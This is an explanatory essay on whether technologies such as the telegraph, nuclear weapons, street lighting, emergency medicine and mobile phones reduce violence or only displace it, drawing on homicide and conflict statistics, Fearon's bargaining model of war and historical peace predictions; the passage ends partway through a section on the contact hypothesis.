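# Does technology reduce violence or only change what causes it? Communication, nuclear weapons and the evidence on peace

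## What would count as reducing violence, and not merely shifting it?

Two kinds of technology have a reputation for preventing war. Means of communication, from the telegraph to the internet, are supposed to help people understand one another and so give them less to fight about. When the first telegraph cable under the Atlantic opened in 1858, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria he hoped it would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship", in a message The Spectator printed that August. Nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent war through fear. On 1 March 1955, Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the British Parliament that he looked forward to a time when "safety will be the sturdy child of terror" (Hansard, 1955). Many scholars have since credited the bomb with the absence of war between the strongest states after 1945. Both claims could be true, or one, or neither. New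 technology could also mostly change how violence starts, who suffers it and where, while leaving the total about the same.

### Violence between people and violence between states

WHO's *World report on violence and health* (2002) sorts violence by who commits it. Interpersonal violence is violence between individuals or small groups, such as assault, child abuse and most murders. Collective violence is violence by organised groups, including riots, civil war, genocide and war between states. (WHO also has a category for violence against oneself, but neither claim about technology concerns suicide.) The report defines violence very broadly, covering force or power "threatened or actual" and psychological as well as physical harm, so on a strict reading a standing threat to destroy another country's cities might already qualify. Most of the evidence on technology and war uses a much narrower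 measure, deaths.

By that measure, war usually kills fewer people than homicide. WHO estimated 520,000 homicides and 310,000 war-related deaths in 2000. In 2021, homicide killed more people than armed conflict and terrorism combined, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime announcement *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*. Homicide seems to have killed more people than war in 2025 too, although the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) ranks it as the third deadliest year for organised violence since 1989. PRIO put the deaths from organised violence that year at 245,000, and Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, put them at more than 255,000. The latest UN global homicide rate quoted by SDG Action, 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, equals roughly 400,000 victims.

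Most of the argument is about wars between states, although a question about whether people have become less violent would seem to call for evidence on murder and assault first. This is partly because both claims concerned nations from the start, and partly because wars are better recorded. A war between states is hard to miss, and researchers conventionally set the threshold for one at 1,000 battle deaths. Assaults are much easier to miss. WHO cites a household survey in South Africa in which between 50% and 80% of victims had medical treatment for a violent injury without reporting it to the police.

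The best reason to include rare wars in a measure of violence is that the worst of them make up a large part of the total. Wars between states are few and mostly short. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites a count of 78 between 1816 and 1985, lasting about fifteen months on average. Only 13 lasted three years or more, but he notes that the long ones are among the most destructive wars of all. The Second World War, on most estimates, killed more people than a century of murder at today's rate would.

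Still, peace between states is a poor measure of how much violence people suffer. Two countries can be at peace with each other while both are very violent internally, and civil war can increase even as interstate war declines.

### Four results that look alike

Suppose a region has ten wars a century, each killing 100,000 people, and then a new technology arrives. The invented numbers below show the differences between four results that people often confuse.

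| Result | Wars per century | Deaths per war | Deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Net fall | 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Displacement | 5 here, 5 elsewhere | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fewer but worse wars | 5 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Same level, different causes | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Someone who counts only the wars in this region will see them halve in three of the four cases, even though the technology has made things worse in one of those three.

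Displacement means that violence prevented in one place, form or time reappears in another. It can be partial. If five wars are prevented but two others break out across the border as a result, the net reduction is three. Detecting displacement requires adding up every form of violence, because different forms can move in different directions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project that counts deaths in organised violence, found that fights between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500 people in 2025, the lowest figure since 2013. Deaths from one-sided violence (the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised group) rose by more than 400% that year, to about 76,500 (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*). Nothing suggests that violence was displaced from Mexican cartels to massacres in Sudan, but an analyst who looked only at non-state conflicts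 would have missed the rise in killings of civilians.

Fewer wars can still mean more violence if each war is deadlier, because average harm is frequency times severity. If the number of wars halves and the deaths in each triple, average harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). More generally, a technology that makes war five times rarer lowers the average only if it makes each war less than five times as deadly. The number of conflicts and the number of deaths don't always rise together. For 2024, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state, a historic high, while total deaths fell slightly. A count of conflicts also gives a major war the same weight as a border skirmish. A year later, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026), only 13 of 65 conflicts reached the level of war, and the fighting between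 Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for 62% of all battle deaths.

The remaining possibility, that the level of violence stays the same while its causes change, is the hardest to test. Latiff (2022), a former American officer who once commanded a nuclear weapons depot, comes close to this view in *Book excerpt*. He argues that the urges behind war (nationalism, ethnic hatred, competition for resources) are old and that new technologies abet them. But he adds that technology sometimes magnifies them. Constant urges do not imply a constant level of violence, because a grudge that once ended in a fistfight can end in a shooting.

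Kenya shows how difficult this test is to apply. Brown and Livingston (2018), in *A New Approach to Assessing the Role of Technology*, describe how text messages spread rumours and sped up revenge attacks after the disputed election of 2007. But pamphlets, radio and political speeches also spread rumours, and the ethnic divisions were much older than the phones. Perhaps the same people would have died without text messages, or perhaps far fewer would have, since the messages came from trusted friends and relatives and reached people across the country almost at once. It is impossible to tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the messages.

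### What would have happened otherwise

A technology reduces violence if there is less violence than there would have been without it, even if there is more than before. Every judgment about whether a technology reduced violence therefore relies on a counterfactual (what would have happened without the technology), though people often leave it unstated.

Whether a programme appears to have reduced violence can depend on the year chosen for comparison. In 1992 the Colombian city of Cali began a programme against violence that included stronger policing, limits on alcohol sales, and a ban on carrying handguns at weekends. WHO reports that the programme succeeded, with the homicide rate falling 30% between 1994 and 1997, from 124 per 100,000 people to 86. But WHO also gives the rate for 1991, before the programme began, and it was 85. Neither comparison shows whether the programme worked. Homicide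 in Cali had been climbing since 1983, and without the programme the rate might have risen past 124, in which case the programme greatly reduced homicide. Or the rate might have fallen from an exceptional peak anyway.

Churchill was unusual in stating his counterfactual explicitly. He told the Commons it was widely believed that, without American nuclear superiority, Europe would already have fallen under Soviet control as far as the Atlantic. This is a claim about conquest or intimidation, and it could be true even if no war would have taken place. In the same speech he said that a ban on nuclear weapons alone might bring peace, but only through the subjugation of the non-communist world. A count of deaths doesn't capture the difference between peace with subjugation and peace without it, and people who disagree about nuclear weapons sometimes disagree about that difference.

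Researchers can better estimate what would have happened without a technology when they have more cases to compare. Mobile phone coverage reached some districts years before others, so they can compare thousands of places with and without it. They can also run experiments that randomly assign who receives a message. For nuclear weapons, there is only one world history since 1945, and no version of it without the bomb to compare it with. Claims about communication are therefore much easier to test than claims about nuclear weapons, whichever are right.

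Even with good comparisons, the answer may differ from place to place. The Kenyan organisation that Brown founded built a network of 65,000 phone users and sent out appeals for calm during the 2013 election, which stayed largely peaceful. Brown and Livingston cite evaluations that attribute this partly to the messages. They conclude that asking whether communication technology is good or bad for peace is too narrow a question, because so much depends on the setting. That is a good reason to expect opposite effects in different countries, but the total effect on violence is still their sum.

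### Why costly wars happen at all

A technology that prevents war has to act on something that causes it, so the two claims need a theory of why wars occur. Most political scientists start from the bargaining model, whose standard statement is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War destroys things and both sides know this beforehand, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer. Fearon's puzzle is why they don't find it.

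Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory, which they can divide as they like. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting does damage worth a to A and b to B, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − a to war. B keeps whatever A does not get, so it prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + b. Any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both states. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, equals the total damage that fighting would do.

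If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Fighting destroys the other 0.2, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war. Fearon makes the same point with money. Two players can share $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each of them, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both.

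In the model, a change in the balance of power moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1. A weapon that makes A stronger therefore changes who gets what, but need not change whether they fight. The costs of war are relative to the value of the prize, so states that care little about what they are disputing have high relative costs even if the war would be small.

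The model treats each state as a single decision-maker that does not like to risk its own survival. It leaves out leaders who start wars and let other people bear the harm. Fearon thought such cases very important in practice but set them aside to see what other causes of war remained. He found three ways for bargaining to fail.

#### Private information, and a motive to misrepresent it

Each state knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. If war costs each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake, A will not accept less than 0.7 of it and B will not give up more than 0.5. Some settlements would still leave both sides better off than fighting, but neither side can tell which ones.

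War can also follow when the two sides agree about their strength. In this example, p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, but A is unsure of B's cost, which has a 60% chance of being 0.3 and a 40% chance of being 0.1. A could demand 0.7, which B would accept in either case, or 0.9, which B would accept if its cost is high and fight over if its cost is low. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average. That is better than a safe 0.7, so a rational A runs a 40% risk of war, even though some settlement would have left both sides better off than fighting.

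If B tells A that it is ready to fight, A has little reason to believe it, because a B that would suffer heavily in a war would say the same to get a better deal. Fearon showed that in a model of this kind, when B's statements carry no penalty and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the announcement does not change the risk of war.

His main example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but made little impression because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904 the obstacle was secrecy. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence,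 gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and proof would have revealed the plan of attack.

States can make their words credible by doing something a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, but this can also start a war.

#### Promises that nobody can enforce

Here both sides have full information and still cannot settle, because one of them would later have reason to break the deal. No court or police force has the power to make states keep it.

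A large advantage from striking first can leave two states with no bargain that both would keep. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake. A is tempted to attack if a bargain gives it less than 0.65, and B is tempted if the bargain gives A more than 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubted that the advantage is ever large enough to rule out every bargain on its own. He thought it more plausible that it narrows the range of bargains both sides would keep, and so makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

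A shift in power over time does similar damage. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is strong it will. The declining state may therefore attack now, in this account less because it fears a later invasion than because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about the growing Russian army. In 1939 Finland refused to give up a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more.

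#### Goods that are hard to divide

States sometimes fight over things that cannot be divided. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, was over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing cause of war, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another matter, or can draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

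Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a problem of making credible promises. With p = 0.6, a lottery that gives A the throne six times in ten is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.3 from a war. Both should prefer the lottery, but they don't hold it because the loser could still go to war afterwards.

Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, adds a fourth item to this list, the costs of peace, which Powell works out in terms of arms. If it is expensive to deter an enemy forever, a state may prefer to pay for one war that removes the threat. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares the outbreak of any particular war to a coin coming up heads. If he is right, one crisis that ended peacefully is very weak evidence for or against a technology, and only rates over many crises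 carry much weight.

### Where communication and weapons enter the model

Communication can bring two estimates of p closer together and correct honest mistakes about what the other side wants. Under the model, there are two reasons to expect less from it than Buchanan did. First, a faster channel carries a bluff as quickly as the truth, so speed does little by itself, and the receiver needs information it can check. Second, better knowledge does not always favour peace. Powell points out that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely. Communication also cannot do much about broken promises, beyond revealing them sooner.

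Destructive weapons raise the costs of war. If both sides' costs rise from 0.1 to 0.4, with p still at 0.6, the bargaining range runs from 0.2 to 1, and both sides prefer almost any settlement to war. Higher costs also discourage gambling. In the example with the uncertain A, if war cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1, demanding 0.9 would be worth only 0.66 on average, and A would take the safe 0.7. Higher costs can even offset an advantage from striking first. With costs of 0.4, the states that had no stable bargain regain a range from 0.35 to 0.85. This works only if the weapons do not increase the reward for attacking first as well, since that would shrink the range again. A wide range also includes very lopsided bargains, such as one in which A, the likely winner of a war, settles for a fifth of the prize.

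Leaders hesitate to go to war because of the destruction they would suffer, so a weapon that deters war in this way also makes any war that still happens more deadly. If it makes war four times as deadly, the average number of deaths falls only if war becomes less than a quarter as frequent.

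## Has technology reduced everyday violence such as assault and murder?

By the best-known estimate, western Europeans killed each other about thirty times as often in the fifteenth century as in the twentieth. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Eisner (2003) combined about 390 local figures from more than ninety historical studies with national statistics from ten countries.

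| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The early figures are rough. In 1278 royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides over twenty-five years, or about six a year. The annual rate was about 15 per 100,000 people if the city had 40,000 inhabitants, but 10 if it had 60,000. Some historians object to calculating medieval rates at all. Eisner replies that an error of 50 or 60% matters little when the fall is at least tenfold. He also notes that early courts tried only a fraction of killers. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court. Trial records therefore probably understate how far homicide fell. The evidence is firmer from 1560, when a continuous series of homicide charges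 begins for the English county of Kent. That series fell roughly tenfold by 1985. Nobody has such long records for assault, although recorded assaults and homicides rose and fell together in several Swedish cities in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

Historians mostly explain the fall in everyday violence by changes in states, courts and manners. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that kings took the right to use force from the nobility, and that growing trade rewarded people who could control their tempers. Courts also became stricter. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher who stabbed a colleague to death for insulting his family paid a fine and went on living a respectable life, because the judges thought the killing honourable. Over the next two centuries, judges in much of Europe came to punish such killings as crimes rather than treat them as disputes for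 two families to settle.

Stricter state control does not easily explain why Italian cities remained violent despite having large police forces, or why homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which lacked a strong central state. Eisner thinks trust in the state mattered more than its power to coerce, and that men gradually stopped feeling obliged to answer insults with knives.

Apart from the printed book, devices hardly appear in these explanations. Eisner, in *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, later compared homicide with book production in European regions between 1450 and 1800. Homicide fell as book production rose, and books statistically accounted for 54% of the variation. He hypothesizes that reading trains self-control. But almost anything that grew over those centuries would correlate with falling homicide, and Venice, one of the great centres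 of early printing, was in the region where homicide fell last.

By the end of the nineteenth century, more than half of all killings in England and Sweden took place within families. This share had risen mainly because men had become much less likely to kill each other in public. The overall homicide rate had fallen to a tenth or less of its level before the sixteenth century, so at most a small part of the earlier violence can have moved into the home.

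### Street lights, cameras and crime next door

Researchers have measured the effects of particular technologies on violence only over much shorter periods. One of the most careful tests examined street lighting, which could prevent crime by making witnesses more likely and letting potential victims see who is nearby. It could also just move robberies to darker streets.

*Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of street lighting. New York police gave the researchers a list of 80 public housing developments with high crime. The researchers paired developments of similar size and crime rate, then randomly chose one of each pair to get bright temporary lighting towers. They also randomised the number of towers at each lit site, above a minimum of two. The lights burned from sunset to sunrise for six months from March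 2016. The trial lost one pair because of a mix-up over a site. The researchers counted serious outdoor night-time crimes, 72% of which were robberies and felony assaults.

In the simplest comparison, between sites with towers and sites without, crime fell by 12%. The standard error was 19%, so this result alone is consistent with the lights having no effect. Chalfin and colleagues' main estimate instead compares the lit sites with each other by number of towers relative to their area. By that estimate, crime fell by 59% at a site with average lighting.

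They then checked whether crime had moved to nearby streets. In the raw data, crime in the two blocks around a site tended to be higher where the site had more lights, which is consistent with some offenders moving, but the pattern was too imprecise to confirm this. So the researchers counted each site and the surrounding two blocks together, and still found a 36% fall in crime. They also found a meaningful fall when they included a wider area. They call 36% a minimum because including streets that got no new lights dilutes the effect even if no offender moves.

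The 36% figure is a minimum only if the comparison among lit sites is sound. In a check that supports this comparison, the researchers gave each unlit site the number of towers its partner had drawn, and these imaginary towers had no clear relation to crime. The lights probably reduced crime, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the 36% figure suggests, because the simple comparison was so weak.

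The effect on total crime was also small. Only about 11% of serious crime at these sites happens outdoors at night, so a 36% fall in those crimes reduces the total by about 4%. Chalfin and colleagues note that a city might expect a similar fall from hiring 10% more police. Thirteen earlier studies in the United States and Britain had put the reduction in crime from lighting at 27%, but none of them assigned the lights at random, and planners often put new lights where crime is already unusually high.

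Cameras are supposed to work in a similar way, by making offences more likely to be seen. Evaluations have generally found modest reductions in theft, especially around parked cars, and little clear effect on violence. This may be because people in a fight are not thinking about cameras.

There is much more evidence on displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing a place or situation. In 102 of them, the evaluators had checked whether crime moved, or whether it also fell in places, times or types of crime that the project had not targeted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, gives the results by type.

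| What might have shifted | Number of checks | Signs that crime moved | Signs that the benefit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The Center concludes that displacement is the exception, that benefits spread about as often, and that the crime displaced is usually less than the crime prevented. This is good evidence against the belief that offenders always go elsewhere. But the even balance in the bottom row depends on the first row, which covers movement between places. Evaluators checked for this far more than for any other type of displacement, and it is the only type for which benefits spread more often than crime moved. Such checks can miss other changes, because a map of burglaries doesn't show a burglar's switch to fraud.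 In the 300 checks for other types, crime seemed to move in 28% and benefits seemed to spread in 17%.

The percentages are shares of checks, so they don't measure how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers also recorded any evidence that was only "consistent with" movement. The projects dealt with crime in general, including theft, and violence may move more or less readily than theft.

### Better surgery and deadlier guns

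Medical technology can reduce murders without preventing attacks. Harris, Thomas and colleagues argued in *Murder and Medicine* (2002) that emergency medicine had greatly reduced murders in the United States in this way. According to California Healthline's *Medical Improvements in Trauma Care Lead to Reduction in Homicide Rate*, police recorded 9,110 homicides and 154,320 aggravated assaults in 1960, so just under 6% of these attacks ended in death. In 1999 they recorded 15,522 homicides and 911,740 assaults, and the share had fallen to 1.67%. If attacks in 1999 had been as deadly as in 1960, about 52,000 people would have died that year. Harris and colleagues' own estimates went as high as 70,000 deaths a year. On this view, the United States became far more violent after 1960, but better medical care kept most of the increase from appearing in the murder statistics.

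The argument depends on police counts of assault. Eckberg (2014) pointed out that the calculated share of attacks that were fatal fell because recorded assaults kept rising while homicides fluctuated. Police count only the assaults they learn of, and they decide which ones are serious. If victims began to report a larger share of assaults, or officers began to classify more of them as serious, attacks would seem to become less deadly even if medicine had not improved.

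Surveys avoid this problem by asking people whether anyone has attacked or threatened them. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Trends in the Lethality of Crime* compares these answers with homicide. Between 1994 and 1999, assaults fell by 41% and homicide fell at a similar rate, so attacks did not become noticeably less deadly.

How quickly victims died before modern medicine gives another estimate of how many deaths medicine could have prevented. Eisner reports that in mid-nineteenth-century New York about a quarter of homicide victims died at once and another quarter within a day. Modern hospitals could save most of the remaining half, and some of those who died within hours, so medicine since the 1850s might have prevented between half and three quarters of such deaths. Harris's figures imply that the share of recorded assaults that were fatal fell by 70% after 1960 alone, which would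 leave very little of the improvement to antibiotics and earlier surgery. Wounds in the two periods differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that part of the fall came from how police recorded assaults.

Medicine cannot explain Europe's long decline in homicide either. Most of the decline happened before the late nineteenth century, and until then doctors could do little for a serious wound.

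Weapons technology can also make violence deadlier. The Council on Criminal Justice estimates that American attacks with guns were five times as likely to kill in 2020 as in 1994. It suggests this was because more people carried guns in public, and because the guns fired faster, held more rounds and used larger calibres. But attacks without guns also became 2.7 times as deadly, which better guns cannot explain. If the causes of that increase affected gun attacks equally, factors specific to guns made those attacks about 1.9 times as deadly (5 ÷ 2.7). That is still a large increase, and it happened while trauma care was presumably improving.

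Comparisons between continents also suggest that guns strongly affect homicide rates but don't fully explain them. According to UN Information Service Vienna (2023), killers used firearms in about 75% of homicides in the Americas in 2021, against 17% in Europe. The Americas had 15 homicides per 100,000 people and Europe had 2.2. Excluding gun killings, the rates were about 3.8 and 1.8. Gun killings therefore make up most of the difference, but people in the Americas also kill each other about twice as often by other means. Without guns, some of the killers would have used knives instead, and some of their victims would have survived, but nobody knows how many.

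### Mobile phones and the American drug trade

Mobile phones may have reduced killing in American cities by changing how drugs were sold, rather than by helping people understand each other better. In the 1980s gangs sold drugs on street corners because buyers and sellers "needed to physically spot each other", according to research quoted by The Washington Times (2019). A busy corner made a lot of money, so gangs fought over it. Once dealers and customers could phone each other and meet anywhere, corners lost much of their value.

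Edlund and Machado, in *It's the phone, stupid* (2019), tested this idea with data on American counties from 1970 to 2009. They used antenna density as a proxy for phone service and found that the spread of service lowered homicide in the 1990s. The effect was concentrated in urban counties, among Black and Hispanic men, and in killings linked to gangs or drugs. They estimated that phones could explain between 19 and 29% of the fall in homicide from 1990 to 2000, according to Hot Air's *Did cell phones lead to lower crime rates in the 1990s?* (2019). Edlund told Columbia Magazine, in *Do Cell Phones Reduce Violent Crime?*, that more dealers could enter the market, profits fell and "there was less to fight over". In the bargaining model, this means the prize shrank while the costs of fighting stayed the same.

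The explanation is plausible and fits the pattern among victims, but a similar pattern could appear without phones. Companies put up antennas where many people lived, and big cities had also suffered the worst of the drug killings, so their homicide rates could fall the most when those killings subsided for any reason. Few Americans owned a mobile phone in the early 1990s, when homicide began to fall, although dealers may have been quicker than most to buy one. Pocket's *The Collapsing Crime Rates of the 90s Might Have Been Driven by Cellphones* also calls the FBI homicide records that Edlund and Machado used "admittedly spotty".

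A more serious problem is that other violence fell too. Fewer turf wars over drugs would explain a drop in gang murders much better than a 41% fall in assaults across the whole country. Something broader was probably reducing violence in the 1990s, and comparing antennas with homicides makes it easy to attribute that effect to phones. The county data also cover only the United States, so they would not show whether the drug trade became more violent in the countries that supplied the drugs.

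### The latest global figures

The global homicide rate fell by 14% between 2015 and 2024, from 5.9 to 5.1 per 100,000 people, according to UN Office on Drugs and Crime figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The decline was uneven, and the number of victims in 2021, about 458,000, was the highest since the series began in 2000, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global killings, murders hit record high in 2021 as post-lockdown stress grew*.

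The spread of mobile phones had no obvious effect on the global murder rate. Billions of people got their first phone in the decade before 2015, and the rate stayed at around 6 per 100,000 people. Phones could still have reduced murder in places where gangs fought over street corners, but they did not reduce it everywhere they spread.

Homicide rates differ far more between regions than they have changed recently. In 2024 Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 homicides per 100,000 people and sub-Saharan Africa 11.7, while eastern and south-eastern Asia had 0.9. People in all these regions have phones, street lights and hospitals, though their quality varies. The UN Statistics Division links the Latin American rate to organised crime and gangs. Murder has recently declined even in this region. InSight Crime (2026), which investigates organised crime there, counted at least 108,838 murders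 in 2025 and found that the median national rate was more than 5% lower than in 2024, although rates in Ecuador and Haiti rose to new highs.

Many killings also happen where street lights make no difference. In 2024, partners or relatives killed almost 60% of female homicide victims and 11% of male victims. Since men make up 80% of victims, partners or relatives commit about a fifth of all homicides. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* also reports that the homicide rate has fallen only half as fast for women as for men.

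### Does technology only shift violence?

The claim that technology only shifts everyday violence is wrong as a general rule. The best estimate is that New York's lights reduced crime by about a third across the lit areas and the next two blocks combined, so they did not merely push it nearby. Emergency medicine has saved people whom others tried to kill, however much of the fall in recorded lethality it explains, and the deaths it prevents are not replaced by deaths elsewhere. But medicine does not make attacks less frequent, so it supports a weaker version of the claim, that people are as violent as ever but fewer of them succeed in killing.

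Violence is more likely to shift elsewhere when it is a means to something people can get in another place. A robber who wants money can try another street. But a man who would have stabbed a neighbour over an insult, as in many of the medieval cases, usually has no reason to look for another victim if the evening passes without a fight, so preventing the fight probably prevents the killing altogether.

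Most wars are more like robberies than quarrels. Governments usually want something, such as territory or influence, and if one way of getting it becomes too dangerous they can wait, arm an ally or put pressure on a weaker country. So even if preventing a street crime rarely leads to another one elsewhere, that is poor evidence that a technology which prevents a war also prevents the violence instead of moving it.

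## Why was each new means of communication expected to bring peace?

When President Buchanan told Queen Victoria in 1858 that he hoped the Atlantic cable would bring peace, the idea was already familiar. *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph* (Bektaş, 2011) traces such predictions from the 1840s onwards. In August 1850, when engineers laid a telegraph cable between Dover and Calais, The Times predicted that instant messages would lead Britain and France to cooperate in everything that might "maintain the peace of the world". Samuel Morse, who built the first long American line, told guests at a London dinner in 1856 that a world joined by telegraph would have "the bond of a firmer peace and a better understanding".

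The Earl of Carlisle, who represented the British crown in Ireland, gave the reasoning most plainly in a speech on the Irish coast in 1857, as ships prepared to lay the first Atlantic cable. He asked "what excuse could there be for war" once a full explanation could cross the ocean faster than lightning.

That cable broke. The one that briefly worked in 1858 took more than sixteen hours to carry the Queen's 98 words and failed after a few hundred messages. Americans still celebrated it with 100-gun salutes and church services, and jewellers sold offcuts of the cable as souvenirs, according to *Techno-nerds in stove-pipe hats* (Standage, 1998). Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, who rushed out a book on the telegraph that year, wrote that "old prejudices and hostilities" could not possibly survive it. The Economist quoted them at the head of a sceptical article, *What the Internet cannot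 do* (2000). Buchanan was more careful. He evidently expected some hostilities, because his message, as printed in The Spectator, also asked all Christian nations to treat the cable as neutral "even in the midst of hostilities".

### From wireless to Facebook

The most quoted prediction comes from Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of wireless telegraphy, who said in 1912 that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. Writers on the internet like to point out the contrast, as Tom Vanderbilt did in an essay excerpted in Afflictor's *The Coming Of The Wireless Era Will Make War Impossible*.

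But Marconi's remark had little to do with nations understanding each other. In the full interview, *Marconi's Plans for the World* (Narodny, 1912), he predicts that wireless will transmit power, heat and even fertiliser for the fields, that governments will own the power stations, and that something close to socialism will follow. He never explains why this would make war ridiculous. Perhaps he thought people with plenty of energy would have less to fight over. He also mentions "military purposes" as a possible use of wireless waves.

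Broadcast radio revived the older argument that better understanding between peoples would bring peace. The BBC took "Nation shall speak peace unto nation" as its motto in 1927. Henry Ford's *My Philosophy of Industry* (1929), which an editor may have mostly written, predicted that films, aeroplanes and radio "will soon bring the world into a complete understanding", and eventually a United States of the World. In July 1962 the Telstar satellite relayed part of President John F. Kennedy's press conference to Europe. He told viewers that carrying messages from both sides of the world was "a very essential requirement for peace".

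Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who popularised the phrase "global village" in the 1960s, told an interviewer in 1967 that the global village guaranteed "maximal disagreement on all points", though he is often counted among the optimists.

The best-known optimist of the 1990s was Nicholas Negroponte, director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Being Global*, a lecture from late in that decade, he said that children then at school quite likely "will not understand nationalism", because any country was a click away. He admitted that a click was not the same as a visit, and that he was partly hoping. By 2013, when those children were adults, he was calling nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet", according to the Long Now Foundation (2013).

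Social media companies later made the same claim about their own services. In 2009 Facebook opened a web page that counted new friendships between Israelis and Palestinians and between other hostile groups. The company wrote that by connecting people from different backgrounds, "we can decrease world conflict in the short and long term". A blog post in The New Atlantis from about the same time quotes the media scholar Clay Shirky as saying "Twitter makes us empathize" and the British prime minister Gordon Brown as saying "You cannot have Rwanda again".

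Brown's reason, unlike Shirky's, was that news of a genocide would now spread fast enough to force outsiders to act. This would require witnesses, but not empathy between the killers and their victims. In 2025, fighters in Sudan filmed their own massacres and posted the videos, but outsiders did not step in to stop the killing.

### Do wars come from misunderstanding?

Marconi and Brown aside, most of these people relied on the same argument:

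1. Nations fight because they are ignorant of each other or prejudiced against each other.
2. Contact removes ignorance and prejudice.
3. The new device greatly increases contact.
4. War will therefore become rarer, or end.

The New Atlantis post lists assumptions behind this argument, among them that no group of people has interests fundamentally different from any other's, and rejects them all. That refutes the claim that better communication will bring perpetual peace, but a more modest claim requires much weaker assumptions. If only a fifth of wars began in misunderstanding, a device that removed misunderstanding would still prevent many deaths. In the bargaining model, some wars start because each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve.

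Carlisle wrongly assumed that a full explanation always makes the person who receives it less hostile. It can also confirm that two sides want things they cannot both have. In 1887, at a dinner for the telegraph's fiftieth anniversary, the physicist William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) observed that Dublin could now send its complaints to London at 462 words a minute. He thought this proved the "utter scientific absurdity" of wanting a separate parliament for Ireland. But London already understood the Irish demand, which the House of Commons had debated at length and voted down the year before. The Irish wanted the power to decide for themselves, which the telegraph could not give them, and in 1919 some of them began a war for it.

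The American Civil War is even harder to reconcile with the first step of the argument. In 1861 the two sides shared a language, a history and one of the densest telegraph networks in the world. Northerners and Southerners knew each other's opinions about slavery very well, yet they fought a war in which at least 620,000 soldiers died.

### Does contact reduce prejudice?

Psychologists have tested the second step thoroughly. The standard theory is the contact hypothesis, which Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Allport thought contact between two groups would reduce prejudice under four conditions: the members meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of the authorities or local custom. He warned that casual contact without these conditions could make prejudice worse.

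Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found that people who had more contact with another group were usually less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was −0.21, so contact statistically accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice (0.21² ≈ 0.04). The link was stronger in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions, but it also appeared when those conditions were not met, so he was probably too pessimistic about ordinary contact.

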